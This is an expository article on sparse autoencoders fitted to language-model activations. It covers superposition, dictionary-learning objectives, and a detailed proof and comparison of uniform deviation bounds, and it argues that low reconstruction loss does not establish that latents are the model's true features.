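# Statistical guarantees for sparse autoencoder features fitted to model activations

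## Sparse autoencoders, dictionary learning and what a guarantee would say

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers fit to the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can inspect. A language model reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words), and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token. This list is the activation, a vector $x$ with $m$ coordinates. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in much of this research, $m$ is 768. The SAE turns each $x$ into a much longer list, nearly all zeros, and rebuilds $x$ from it. Researchers then look at the texts on which a given entry in the longer list is nonzero. If those texts are all in French, researchers may interpret the entry as the model's own representation of French.

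Statistical arguments could partly justify that reading. An SAE is an estimate from a finite sample of activations, and statisticians have studied a closely related problem, sparse dictionary learning, for decades.

### Why the longer list

Looking for concepts in single neurons, the coordinates of $x$, mostly fails because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, as *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed in very small networks. Under this hypothesis, a network can store more features than it has dimensions when the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Each feature gets a direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap a little.

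The number of unit vectors whose pairwise inner products all stay below a fixed tolerance grows exponentially with the dimension (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*), so there is plenty of room for nearly orthogonal feature directions. Because these directions are not exactly orthogonal, the features interfere with one another. In Levine's example, five feature directions form a regular pentagon in the plane. When two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, projecting the activation onto the first direction gives 1.31 instead of 1. An error of that size is tolerable when few features are active at once, but may not be when many are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three directions at 120 degrees to one another. When all three features are active at equal strength, they sum to the zero vector, so no decoder can distinguish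 this case from one where no features are active.

In this picture, an activation $x$ is a sum of a few feature directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present, plus noise. It does not fit everything, since language models appear to arrange days and months in circles, which need two dimensions. If the picture holds, and the directions are known and close enough to orthogonal in small groups, a convex program can find which features are active in a given $x$. Compressed sensing is the study of this problem. In a trained network, however, the directions are not known, so both they and the strengths have to be estimated from the activations alone.

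### Two objectives

Collect $p$ candidate directions as the columns of an $m \times p$ matrix $D$, the dictionary. Its columns are the atoms, and $p$ is normally much larger than $m$. A code $z$ is a vector of $p$ coefficients, mostly zero, with $x \approx Dz$. In the formulation of Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations*, the loss of a dictionary on one activation is

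$$f_x(D) \;=\; \inf_{z \in \mathbb{R}^p}\; \tfrac12 \|x - Dz\|_2^2 + g(z).$$

The function $g$ makes codes sparse. It can be $\lambda\|z\|_1$, a multiple of the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries, or a function that is zero for codes with at most $k$ nonzero entries and infinite for all others. Dictionary learning then minimizes the average loss over the sample among dictionaries $D$ in an admissible set $\mathcal{D}$, usually those whose atoms have length one.

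Because of the infimum, the loss uses the best code that exists for each activation, however hard that code is to find. Finding it is NP-hard in general when the code is limited to $k$ nonzero entries. Practical algorithms alternate between computing approximate codes and updating $D$. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026), these algorithms do not scale to the millions or billions of tokens needed to interpret a modern model.

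An SAE avoids the search. It computes the code in one pass, with an encoder matrix $W$ and a bias $b$:

$$z = \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad \hat x = Dz + c, \qquad \ell_\theta(x) = \|x - \hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda S(z).$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple function that sets most entries to zero, $S$ is a sparsity penalty, $c$ is an offset and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together. We call one coordinate of $z$, with its row of $W$ and its column of $D$, a latent rather than a feature, because whether it corresponds to a feature of the model has yet to be established. For the same dictionary, offset, penalty and loss scale, the encoder's code can at best match the optimal one. The shortfall is called the amortisation gap, and because of it a theorem about $f_x$ does not automatically apply to $\ell_\theta$.

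Four versions of the SAE account for most current work, and they differ in $\sigma$ and $S$.

- The ReLU SAE replaces negative entries of $Wx+b$ by zero and takes $S(z) = \|z\|_1$. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, point out that this penalises the size of the coefficients as well as their number. It also needs decoder columns of fixed length, since otherwise shrinking the encoder and stretching the decoder would lower the penalty and change nothing else.
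- The TopK SAE of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the $k$ largest entries and zeroes the rest. It has no sparsity penalty, only an auxiliary term to revive latents that have stopped firing.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applies the limit to a whole batch: out of $B$ activations it keeps the $Bk$ largest entries, so some tokens get more latents than others. After training, a fixed threshold takes over.
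- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced for SAEs, zeroes each entry below a learned threshold, leaves the others as they are, and penalises $\|z\|_0$, the number of nonzero entries.

Sparse autoencoders vary widely in size. Bussmann and colleagues fitted autoencoders with 3,072 to 24,576 latents to activations from GPT-2 small, or four to thirty-two times the activation dimension. Gao and colleagues fitted one with 16 million latents to GPT-4 activations, using 40 billion tokens.

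### Loss on the sample and loss in general

Write $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the activations used in the fit. The empirical risk of a dictionary is its average loss on them, and the population risk is its expected loss on a fresh draw from the same distribution:

$$F_n(D) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n f_{x_i}(D), \qquad F(D) = \mathbb{E}\, f_x(D).$$

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, define the same pair for an SAE, with $\ell_\theta$ in place of $f_x$. (BatchTopK fits the definition awkwardly. During training, its loss on one activation depends on which others share the batch.)

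Training can only lower the empirical risk; the population risk is what anyone cares about. For a dictionary fixed before the data arrive, the law of large numbers brings the two together. The fitted dictionary is another matter, because training selected it for doing well on these particular $n$ activations. What covers that case is the uniform deviation,

$$\sup_{D \in \mathcal{D}} \, |F_n(D) - F(D)|,$$

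the largest gap between the two risks over every dictionary that training could have chosen. If it is at most $\eta$, the dictionary with the lowest empirical risk has a population risk at most $2\eta$ above the best possible. Gribonval and colleagues prove that for independent draws, and under conditions on the penalty, the admissible set and the distribution, the uniform deviation is with high probability no larger than a constant times $\sqrt{\log n / n}$. The bound holds at every admissible dictionary at once, so it also covers one at which an imperfect training run happens to stop.

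### Four questions

That guarantee is about loss. Showing that a latent is a feature of the model requires answering further questions, and positive answers to the earlier ones do not settle the later ones.

1. Does a low loss on the training activations mean a low loss on new ones?
2. Does the population risk have a single best dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its atoms?
3. Are the atoms of that dictionary the true features, the directions that generated the activations?
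4. Does training arrive at it?

Of the questions listed, uniform deviation settles only generalisation. Whether there is a single best dictionary (identifiability) depends on the distribution of activations and on the loss, so collecting more data cannot make the dictionary identifiable. Even a unique dictionary may not determine which atoms are active in a given sentence. Nelson and colleagues construct a dictionary for which, given any continuous sparse encoder, there is another encoder that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different latents on a set of inputs with positive probability. Their construction does not show that this happens with every dictionary.

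A dictionary can be the unique optimum and still not contain the model's true features. Suppose two features are always active together and at equal strength, so only their sum appears in the activations. A single atom along that sum reconstructs them with one active latent instead of two, so a sparsity penalty or limit favours the merged atom. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always co-occur.

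The training loss is not jointly convex in the encoder and dictionary. Gradient descent from a random starting point may therefore end at a solution much worse than the best one, or at a different solution on each run.

A theorem of Ghosh and colleagues shows most clearly how the questions fit together. They compare an SAE trained on a full sample with one trained on a random fraction of it, using the same objective. They assume that both empirical risks converge uniformly to the same population risk, that training approaches the empirical optimum, and that all minimisers of the population risk share one set of encoder and decoder directions. Under these assumptions, the two SAEs converge to the same directions, up to the order of the latents. The proof is short because the assumptions supply nearly all of the argument. None of them requires the shared directions to be the true ones, so both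 SAEs could converge on the merged atom of the previous example and match each other perfectly.

Nobody can observe the true concepts in a trained model, so Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as agreement between independent training runs, on codes as well as dictionaries, and treat it as a prerequisite for recovering anything. That seems right, since at most one of two different dictionaries can be correct, but runs that agree may still both be wrong.

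### A round cloud

In two dimensions, the loss can fail to determine the features. Suppose a TopK SAE with four latents and $k = 1$ is fitted to activations spread evenly around the unit circle. Its encoder rows equal its decoder columns and it has no biases, so each point activates the atom nearest to it in angle, and the SAE reconstructs the point by projecting it onto that atom. The squared error is $\sin^2\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the point and the atom.

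Place the atoms at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The angle $\alpha$ is then spread evenly between 0 and 45 degrees, and the population risk is

$$\frac{4}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi/4} \sin^2\alpha \; d\alpha \;=\; \frac12 - \frac1\pi \;\approx\; 0.18.$$

Placing the four atoms at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees instead gives the same risk, 0.18, by the same calculation. No arrangement of four atoms has a lower risk, so both dictionaries are optimal, as is every rotation in between. The two dictionaries have no atom in common, and their closest atoms are 45 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.71.

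This argument does not depend on the circle or on the choice of $k$. Rotating an activation and a dictionary together leaves $\|x - Dz\|$ unchanged, and the penalty involves only $z$. So for any rotationally invariant distribution, $F(QD) = F(D)$ for every rotation $Q$, however small the uniform deviation is. With a billion points, the empirical risk barely changes as the dictionary rotates. The angle of its minimum depends on chance variation in the sample, and a second billion points would put it somewhere else. Each fit still has a nearly perfect guarantee about its loss on new points.

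If each point in the sample instead sits at one of the four compass points, the upright dictionary has zero error and the diagonal one has an error of 0.5, so the loss now identifies the directions that generated the data. The SAE and the number of points are the same as before, and only the distribution has changed.

Using more latents lowers the error on the round cloud but doesn't make the atoms more meaningful. Sixteen evenly spaced atoms reduce the error to about 0.013, and rotating them all together still doesn't change it. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k = 1$ reconstructs perfectly and has no structure.

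Real activations are not spread evenly in all directions. If they were, SAEs would not find the interpretable latents they do. But wherever activations fill a small subspace roughly evenly, the loss does little to determine which axes the SAE uses within it. Ghosh and colleagues cite a result of this kind, in which the latents that change with the random seed cluster in subspaces that are themselves reproducible.

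### What hangs on the difference

Researchers use SAE latents to steer models, explain their behaviour and oversee them. For example, a team might label a latent "French" and switch it off to stop a model from writing French. The team assumes that the latent's direction is one the model uses, not just one of many that would reconstruct the activations equally well. A team that monitors a model by raising an alarm when a latent fires also assumes that the concept is absent when the latent doesn't fire. Low reconstruction error does not support either assumption.

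Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. One level is recovering the directions, another is preserving the model's behaviour when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and a third is changing behaviour through the claimed pathway by intervening on the feature. They say explicitly that one level does not imply the next.

An SAE can score highly on preserving a model's behaviour and still make the model substantially worse. When Gao and colleagues substituted the output of their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, the SAE scored 98.2% on the customary scale, where deleting the activation counts as zero. Yet the language-modelling loss was that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

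*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stays frozen at random values. The frozen versions did only modestly worse when their reconstructions replaced the original activations, and they trailed by 3 to 8% on a test of whether five latents together can detect a known concept. A version whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random start closely matched fully trained ReLU SAEs on the reconstruction measures, and sometimes beat them. Because directions close to random can produce scores like these, a good score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features, though the results don't show that trained SAEs find nothing. The underlying difficulty, as Shu and colleagues point out, is that a trained language model has no ground-truth labels to check the latents against.

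## The uniform deviation bound for dictionary learning and its proof

The question with the most complete answer is whether a low loss on the training activations carries over to new ones. For dictionary learning, the bound of Gribonval and colleagues covers a wide range of penalties and distributions. The proof combines standard tools. Most of it shows that a small change in the dictionary changes the loss only a little, and the conditions on the penalty are needed for this step.

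### The conditions

The penalty $g$ must satisfy one of two sets of conditions. The first suits penalties that grow with the code, such as $\lambda\|z\|_1$.

- A1: $g$ is never negative.
- A2: $g$ is lower semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a point never exceeds the limit of its values along a sequence approaching that point. Together with A1 and A3, this ensures that a best code exists.
- A3: $g$ is coercive, so $g(z)$ goes to infinity as the code grows.
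- A4: $g(0) = 0$.

What the proof needs from such a penalty is a limit on the size of a code that costs at most $t$:

$$\bar g(t) = \sup\{\|z\|_1 : g(z) \le t\}.$$

For $g(z) = \lambda\|z\|_1$ this is simply $t/\lambda$.

A hard limit of $k$ nonzero entries violates A3, because a code with a single nonzero entry has zero penalty, however large that entry is. For penalties of this type, the theorem uses other conditions, which also involve the dictionary.

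- B1: $g$ is zero on a set $\mathcal{K}$ of allowed codes and infinite elsewhere.
- B2: there is a $\kappa > 0$ such that $\kappa\|z\|_1^2 \le \|Dz\|_2^2$ for every allowed code $z$ and every admissible dictionary $D$.
- B3: the zero code is allowed.

B2 prevents large coefficients from cancelling to produce a small reconstruction. For $k$-sparse codes, it follows from the lower restricted isometry condition, which requires that, for some fixed $\delta < 1$, $(1-\delta)\|z\|_2^2 \le \|Dz\|_2^2$ for every $k$-sparse $z$. Since $\|z\|_1^2 \le k\|z\|_2^2$ for these codes, B2 then holds with $\kappa = (1-\delta)/k$. Under B1 to B3, $\bar g(t)$ is defined as $2\sqrt{2t/\kappa}$.

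The bound requires the activations to be independent draws from one distribution, but activations from neighbouring tokens of a text don't meet this requirement. The distribution must also meet two other conditions.

- C1: the mean of $\|x\|_2\,\bar g(\|x\|_2^2/2)$ is finite.
- C2: there are constants $c > 0$ and $T$, possibly infinite, such that for every single admissible dictionary $\Pr(|F_n(D) - F(D)| > c\tau) \le 2e^{-n\tau^2}$ whenever $0 \le \tau \le T$.

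(This $c$ is unrelated to the offset in an SAE's decoder.) If no activation is longer than $R$, both conditions hold, with $c = R^2/\sqrt8$ and $T = \infty$. Unbounded activations are also allowed if long ones are rare enough. When $\Pr(\|x\|_2^2 \ge At) \le e^{-t}$ for all $t \ge 1$, C2 holds with $c = 12A$ and $T = 1$, and C1 holds for all the usual penalties. Activations generated as a sum of $k$ atoms plus noise satisfy this tail bound if neither the coefficients nor the noise has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Then $A$ is proportional to $k\sigma_z^2 + m\sigma_e^2$, where $\sigma_z$ and $\sigma_e$ are the scales of a coefficient and of the noise in one coordinate.

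### The theorem

The bound depends on the covering number of the set $\mathcal{D}$ of admissible dictionaries. We measure the distance between two dictionaries by the largest distance between corresponding atoms, and assume that $(C/\epsilon)^h$ balls of radius $\epsilon$ suffice to cover $\mathcal{D}$ for every $\epsilon \le 1$. For dictionaries with unit-norm atoms, $C = 3$ and $h = mp$, the number of entries in the dictionary matrix.

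Choose any $L$ larger than the mean in C1, and a number $u \ge 0$ that sets the confidence level. Define

$$\beta = h\cdot\max\Big\{\log\frac{2LC}{c},\,1\Big\}, \qquad \eta_n = 3c\sqrt{\frac{\beta\log n}{n}} + c\sqrt{\frac{\beta+u}{n}}.$$

Then, for $u \le nT^2 - \beta\log n$,

$$\sup_{D\in\mathcal{D}} |F_n(D) - F(D)| \le \eta_n$$

except with probability at most $\Lambda_n(L) + 2e^{-u}$. Here $\Lambda_n(L)$ is the probability that the sample average of $\|x_i\|_2\,\bar g(\|x_i\|_2^2/2)$ exceeds $L$. It goes to zero as $n$ grows, and for activations no longer than $R$ it is exactly zero at $L = R\,\bar g(R^2/2)$.

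The lemma used to prove the theorem requires a minimum sample size that the theorem's statement omits. The ratio $n/\log n$ must be at least 8, at least $\beta/T^2$, and at least $(c/2L)^2\beta$. Under B1 to B3, the last of these bounds is multiplied by $1/\kappa$ if $\kappa$ is below 1. For $k$-sparse codes and activations in the unit ball, the last bound is $\beta/128$, which is a mild requirement. The lemma also reduces the factor 3 in $\eta_n$ to 2 for penalties that satisfy A1 to A4, and for hard limits when the set of dictionaries is convex.

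### The proof

*On the Sample Complexity of Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Seibert, Kleinsteuber and colleagues, 2014) gives the full argument for the easiest case to follow, in which the atoms have unit norm, the activations lie in the unit ball, and the penalty is a power of a norm.

Start with one activation $x$ and two dictionaries $D$ and $D'$ at distance $\Delta$. Let $z$ be the best code for $x$ under $D$. It may not be the best code under $D'$, but it is available there, so $f_x(D')$ is at most the loss of $z$ under $D'$. Expanding the square gives

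$$f_x(D') - f_x(D) \;\le\; \|x - Dz\|_2\,\|(D'-D)z\|_2 + \tfrac12\|(D'-D)z\|_2^2 .$$

Since $(D'-D)z$ is a weighted sum of the differences between atoms, its length is at most $\Delta\|z\|_1$. The other quantities are controlled by comparing $z$ with the zero code, whose loss is $\frac12\|x\|_2^2$. The best code cannot do worse than that. Hence $\|x-Dz\|_2 \le \|x\|_2$ and $g(z) \le \frac12\|x\|_2^2$, and the second inequality means that $\|z\|_1 \le \bar g(\|x\|_2^2/2)$. The loss therefore changes by at most

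$$\|x\|_2\,\bar g(\|x\|_2^2/2)\cdot\Delta$$

plus a term proportional to $\Delta^2$. To remove the squared term, walk from $D$ to $D'$ along a straight line in $N$ equal steps. The linear terms add up to the same total as before, while the squared terms add up to only $1/N$ of what they were, and $N$ can be as large as we like. The dictionaries along the way don't have unit-norm atoms, but the inequality holds for any matrix. With $\lambda\|z\|_1$ as the penalty and activations of length at most 1, the loss is thus Lipschitz in the dictionary with constant $L = 1/(2\lambda)$: moving every atom by at most $\Delta$ changes the loss by at most $L\Delta$.

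Under hard sparsity, this step requires B2. The reconstruction $Dz$ has length at most $2\|x\|_2$, and B2 turns this into $\|z\|_1 \le 2\|x\|_2/\sqrt\kappa$. Without B2 the step can fail, as an example with three-dimensional activations, two atoms and $k = 2$ shows. Suppose the first atom is $e_1$ and the second is $\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}\,e_1 + \epsilon e_2$, where $e_1, e_2, e_3$ are the coordinate directions. Both atoms are orthogonal to the activation $x = e_3$, so its loss is $\frac12$. If the second atom is instead $\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}\,e_1 + \epsilon e_3$, subtracting a multiple of the first atom from it and dividing by $\epsilon$ reproduces $x$ exactly, so the loss is zero. The loss has dropped by $\frac12$ although one atom has moved by only $\sqrt2\,\epsilon$, which can be arbitrarily small. The code that achieves this has entries of size about $1/\epsilon$. *The Sample Complexity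 of Dictionary Learning* (Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein, 2010) uses a construction of this kind to prove that no single Lipschitz constant works for all unit-norm dictionaries under hard sparsity.

The straight-line walk also fails under hard sparsity, because the line between two dictionaries that satisfy B2 may pass through dictionaries that violate it. The squared term then stays in the bound, which is why the factor is 3 instead of 2.

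Next comes the cover. Pick dictionaries from $\mathcal{D}$ one at a time, each more than $\epsilon$ away from all those already picked, until no more fit. Every dictionary in $\mathcal{D}$ is now within $\epsilon$ of a picked one. The balls of radius $\epsilon/2$ around the picked dictionaries do not overlap, and all of them lie inside a ball of radius $1 + \epsilon/2$ around zero. In a space with $mp$ coordinates volume grows as the radius to the power $mp$, so the number of picked dictionaries is at most

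$$\Big(\frac{1+\epsilon/2}{\epsilon/2}\Big)^{mp} = \Big(1+\frac2\epsilon\Big)^{mp} \le \Big(\frac3\epsilon\Big)^{mp}.$$

For four atoms in the plane and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is $30^8$, or about 656 billion. But 32 balls of that radius cover the circle, so $32^4$ dictionaries, about a million, are enough. Since the result depends only on the logarithm of the count, the overcount only raises that term from about 14 to about 27.

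For a single fixed dictionary, the empirical risk is an average of independent numbers. With activations in the unit ball, each of these lies between 0 and $\frac12$, again because the zero code is available. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of bounded independent variables, gives

$$\Pr\big(|F_n(D) - F(D)| > \gamma\big) \le 2e^{-8n\gamma^2},$$

which is C2 with $c = 1/\sqrt8$. For unbounded activations a Bernstein inequality takes its place.

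It remains to put the pieces together. Let $D_j$ be the picked dictionary nearest to $D$. Both risks change by at most $L\epsilon$ between $D$ and $D_j$, so

$$|F_n(D) - F(D)| \;\le\; L\epsilon + |F_n(D_j) - F(D_j)| + L\epsilon .$$

By a union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities, the chance that any picked dictionary has a gap larger than $c\tau$ is at most $2(3/\epsilon)^{mp}e^{-n\tau^2}$. Setting $\tau^2 = (mp\log(3/\epsilon) + u)/n$ makes this bound equal to $2e^{-u}$. The uniform deviation is therefore at most $2L\epsilon + c\tau$ with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-u}$.

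A finer cover reduces $2L\epsilon$ but increases $\tau$. Gribonval and colleagues choose $\epsilon = \frac{c}{2L}\sqrt{\beta\log n/n}$, which makes $2L\epsilon$ equal to $c\sqrt{\beta\log n/n}$. The exponent $mp\log(3/\epsilon)$ is then at most $\beta + \frac12\beta\log n$, so $c\tau$ is at most $c\sqrt{\beta\log n/(2n)} + c\sqrt{(\beta+u)/n}$. Adding $2L\epsilon$ and $c\tau$ and rounding $1 + 1/\sqrt2$ up to 2 gives $\eta_n$. The $\log n$ factor appears because the cover must become finer as the sample grows.

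The earlier claim about the dictionary with the lowest empirical risk now takes one more line to prove. Let $\hat D$ minimise the empirical risk and $D^\star$ the population risk. Then

$$F(\hat D) - F(D^\star) = \big[F(\hat D) - F_n(\hat D)\big] + \big[F_n(\hat D) - F_n(D^\star)\big] + \big[F_n(D^\star) - F(D^\star)\big] \le 2\eta_n ,$$

because the uniform deviation bounds the outer brackets and the middle one is not positive. If training stops at a dictionary whose empirical risk is $\rho$ above the minimum, the middle bracket is at most $\rho$ and the total is at most $2\eta_n + \rho$. The theorem has nothing to offer on the size of $\rho$.

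### Values of β

With unit-norm atoms and activations in the unit ball, the logarithm in $\beta$ depends only on the Lipschitz constant:

| Restriction on the code | $L$ | $\beta$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| penalty $\lambda\Vert z\Vert_1$ | $1/(2\lambda)$ | $mp\cdot\max\{\log(3\sqrt8/\lambda),\,1\}$ |
| constraint $\Vert z\Vert_1 \le s$ | $s$ | $mp\cdot\max\{\log(6\sqrt8\,s),\,1\}$ |
| at most $k$ nonzero entries, lower restricted isometry with constant $\delta$ | $2\sqrt{k/(1-\delta)}$ | $mp\cdot\log\big(12\sqrt{8k/(1-\delta)}\big)$ |

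Seibert and colleagues report values eight times smaller, only because they move the factor $c^2 = 1/8$ from $\eta_n$ into $\beta$.

In every row, $\beta$ is the number of dictionary entries times a modest factor. For the L1 penalty, the factor is 4.4 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 6.7 at $\lambda = 0.01$. (At $\lambda \ge 1$, the best code is zero for every activation, so there is nothing to learn.) For hard sparsity, it is 3.5 when $k = 1$ and 6.8 when $k = 64$ and $\delta = 0.9$. Raising $\delta$ to 0.999999 increases the factor only to 12.5. The theorem requires some $\delta$ below 1 that holds for all admissible dictionaries, but $\beta$ depends only weakly on how close that $\delta$ is to 1. These figures do not establish whether trained SAEs satisfy any such condition.

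Further restrictions on the dictionaries lower $h$. For example, if each atom has at most $q$ nonzero coordinates in a fixed orthonormal basis, $h$ falls from $mp$ to $qp$, and the factor gains a $\log(em/q)$ term.

The round cloud shows how loose the bound can be. With four unit-norm atoms in the plane and $k = 1$, we have $\kappa = 1$ and $\beta \approx 28$. The dictionary with atoms at the compass points has a population risk of 0.09 (half the earlier figure of 0.18, since $f_x$ includes a factor of $\frac12$). For $n = 10{,}000$ and $u = 5$, which gives a failure probability of about 1.3%, $\eta_n$ is 0.19, about twice that risk. With a million points, it falls to 0.023. For this one dictionary, the typical gap between empirical and population risk at 10,000 points is under 0.001. The uniform deviation must be larger because it is the largest gap over all dictionaries, but probably only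 by a small factor.

### Two earlier bounds

Two earlier analyses reach similar conclusions by different routes, and in some settings they are sharper. Maurer and Pontil (2010), in *K-Dimensional Coding Schemes in Hilbert Spaces*, bound the deviation without any reference to the dimension of the data. They factor the dictionary as $D = US$, where $S$ is a $p \times p$ matrix and $U$ maps $\mathbb{R}^p$ into the data space without changing lengths. Only $S$ needs a cover. They handle $U$ with Gaussian averages, random sums that measure how well a class of functions can fit noise, and these do not depend on $m$ here. For the loss $\|x - Dz\|_2^2$, activations in the unit ball, atoms no longer than 1 and codes with $\|z\|_1 \le s$, where $s \ge 1$, their result is

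$$F(D) - F_n(D) \;\le\; \frac{p}{\sqrt n}\Big(14s + \tfrac12\sqrt{\log(16ns^2)}\Big) + \sqrt{\frac{u}{2n}}$$

for all dictionaries at once, with probability at least $1 - e^{-u}$. The same holds with the sides of the difference exchanged.

Maurer and Pontil's bound has a factor $p$ where the bound of Gribonval and colleagues has $\sqrt{mp}$. This is better for signal processing with very long signals and few atoms, but worse for an SAE, which has several times more latents than activation dimensions. Maurer and Pontil also note, in a remark, that in finite dimensions one can cover the whole dictionary instead, which gives a leading term of order $\sqrt{mp\log n/n}$. Their work therefore already contained the scaling with the number of dictionary entries, $mp$. However, their framework has no penalty like $\lambda\|z\|_1$ and requires a hard constraint that keeps all reconstructions bounded.

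Vainsencher and colleagues cover the dictionary too. They assume that every activation has length exactly 1, and they measure the error as $\|x - Dz\|_2$, without the square. For codes with $\|z\|_1 \le s$ they prove

$$F(D) - F_n(D) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{mp\,\log(4s\sqrt n)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac{u}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac4n}.$$

For $k$-sparse codes, $k/(1-\delta)$ replaces $s$, where $\delta$ now limits the coherence of the dictionary. The Babel function measures coherence by summing, for each atom, the absolute inner products with the $k-1$ other atoms most aligned with it, and taking the largest of these sums. This value must be at most $\delta < 1$ for every admissible dictionary.

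Coherence below $\delta$ implies the lower restricted isometry with the same $\delta$, but the converse is false. For example, if 32 atoms all have pairwise inner products of 0.1 and $k = 32$, the Babel function is 3.1, so the coherence condition fails badly. Yet the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products is 0.9, so the lower restricted isometry holds with $\delta = 0.1$. Gribonval and colleagues found their weaker condition by examining which part of the coherence assumption the earlier proof used. Vainsencher and colleagues defend the stronger condition by showing that almost all dictionaries with randomly drawn atoms satisfy it in high dimensions, provided that $k\log p$ is small compared with $\sqrt m$, but training does not draw atoms at random.

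| | Activations | Codes | Dictionaries | Leading term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maurer and Pontil | unit ball, any dimension | $\Vert z\Vert_1 \le s$ | atoms no longer than 1 | $p\,(14s + \frac12\sqrt{\log(16ns^2)})/\sqrt n$ |
| Vainsencher and colleagues | unit sphere | $\Vert z\Vert_1 \le s$, or $k$-sparse | unit-norm atoms; low coherence if $k$-sparse | $\sqrt{mp\log(4s\sqrt n)/(2n)}$, with $s = k/(1-\delta)$ if $k$-sparse |
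| Gribonval and colleagues | bounded, or with light tails | general penalties, or $k$-sparse | unit-norm atoms; lower restricted isometry if $k$-sparse | $2c\sqrt{\beta\log n/n}$, or $3c\sqrt{\beta\log n/n}$ if $k$-sparse |

With $s = 1$ and $n = 10^8$, the dimension-free bound is tighter than that of Vainsencher and colleagues only when $m$ is more than about fifty times $p$. This comparison is rough because one error is squared and the other is not, though both lie between 0 and 1. For the same $s$ and $n$, the coefficient of $\sqrt{mp/n}$ is 2.3 in the bound of Vainsencher and colleagues and 5.7 in that of Gribonval and colleagues, even though the latter's loss has half the range. The older bound is therefore clearly sharper where both apply, but the newer one also covers penalised codes, activations off the unit sphere and more coherent dictionaries.

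Most of that difference comes from one choice in the proof. Liu, Tao and Xu (2016), in *Dimensionality-Dependent Generalization Bounds for k-Dimensional Coding Schemes*, point out that $\beta\log n$ multiplies two logarithms where a sum would do, and the product is the larger whenever both exceed 2. The repair is easy to see from the steps above. With $\epsilon = 1/(L\sqrt n)$, the uniform deviation for penalties satisfying A1 to A4 is at most

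$$\frac{2}{\sqrt n} + c\sqrt{\frac{mp\log(3L\sqrt n) + u}{n}} ,$$

and the coefficient falls from 5.7 to 1.1. Nothing else in the argument changes, so anyone who wants to put numbers into the theorem should use this form.

### Where the bound is loose

Gribonval and colleagues name the "rather crude use of union bounds and covering numbers" as the main limitation of their approach. The union bound adds up the failure probabilities of the dictionaries in the cover as if each failed separately, but neighbouring dictionaries have nearly the same loss on every activation and tend to fail together.

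Principal component analysis (PCA), which fits a $p$-dimensional subspace to the data, illustrates how loose the general bound can be. In this framework, PCA is dictionary learning with $p \le m$ orthonormal atoms and no sparsity. The exponent $h$ is then $mp - p(p+1)/2$, which is 37,125 for 50 components of 768-dimensional data. Maurer and Pontil obtain a deviation of order $\sqrt{p/n}$ for the same problem, which replaces 37,125 with 50 and removes the logarithms. Gribonval and colleagues call their result for PCA "disappointingly pessimistic" and think this is probably because their framework is so general. They sketch how one might remove the dependence on $m$ in the general case, but do not carry it out.

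The Lipschitz constant $L$ is also a worst-case estimate. It is computed as if the best code were as large as the penalty permits and the residual were as long as the activation, which cannot both be true of a code that reconstructs well. This matters little because the deviation bound depends on $L$ only logarithmically.

Their rate is also slow. Halving the deviation takes a little over four times as many activations, whereas a fast rate, of order $1/n$, would need only about twice as many. Gribonval and colleagues do not prove a fast rate and doubt whether one is realistic in so general a setting. Lower bounds for k-means clustering, where each code selects a single atom with coefficient 1, support this doubt by showing that $1/\sqrt n$ is the best possible order in the worst case.

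Vainsencher and colleagues get around this by multiplying the empirical risk by a factor greater than 1. They bound $F(D)$ by $\frac{K}{K-1}F_n(D)$, for any $K > 1$, plus a term of order $mp\log n/n$. The term's constant is $6K\cdot480^2$, or about 2.8 million for $K = 2$, so the term exceeds the largest possible error until $n$ is millions of times $mp$. They present the bound as evidence about how dictionary learning behaves and don't claim that its numerical values are useful.

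Liu and colleagues get a similar effect at a much lower cost. When the loss lies between 0 and 1 and codes have Euclidean length at most 1, the leading term of their bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2F_n(D)\,\big(mp\log(\cdot) + \log(2/\alpha)\big)}{n}},$$

where the inner logarithm grows with $m$, $p$ and $n$, and $\alpha$ is the failure probability. The deviation now shrinks with the empirical risk. At $F_n(D) = 0.01$ the leading term is a fifth of what Hoeffding's inequality gives, which matters for dictionaries that reconstruct well. For an empirical risk above about a quarter, Hoeffding's inequality is the better choice.

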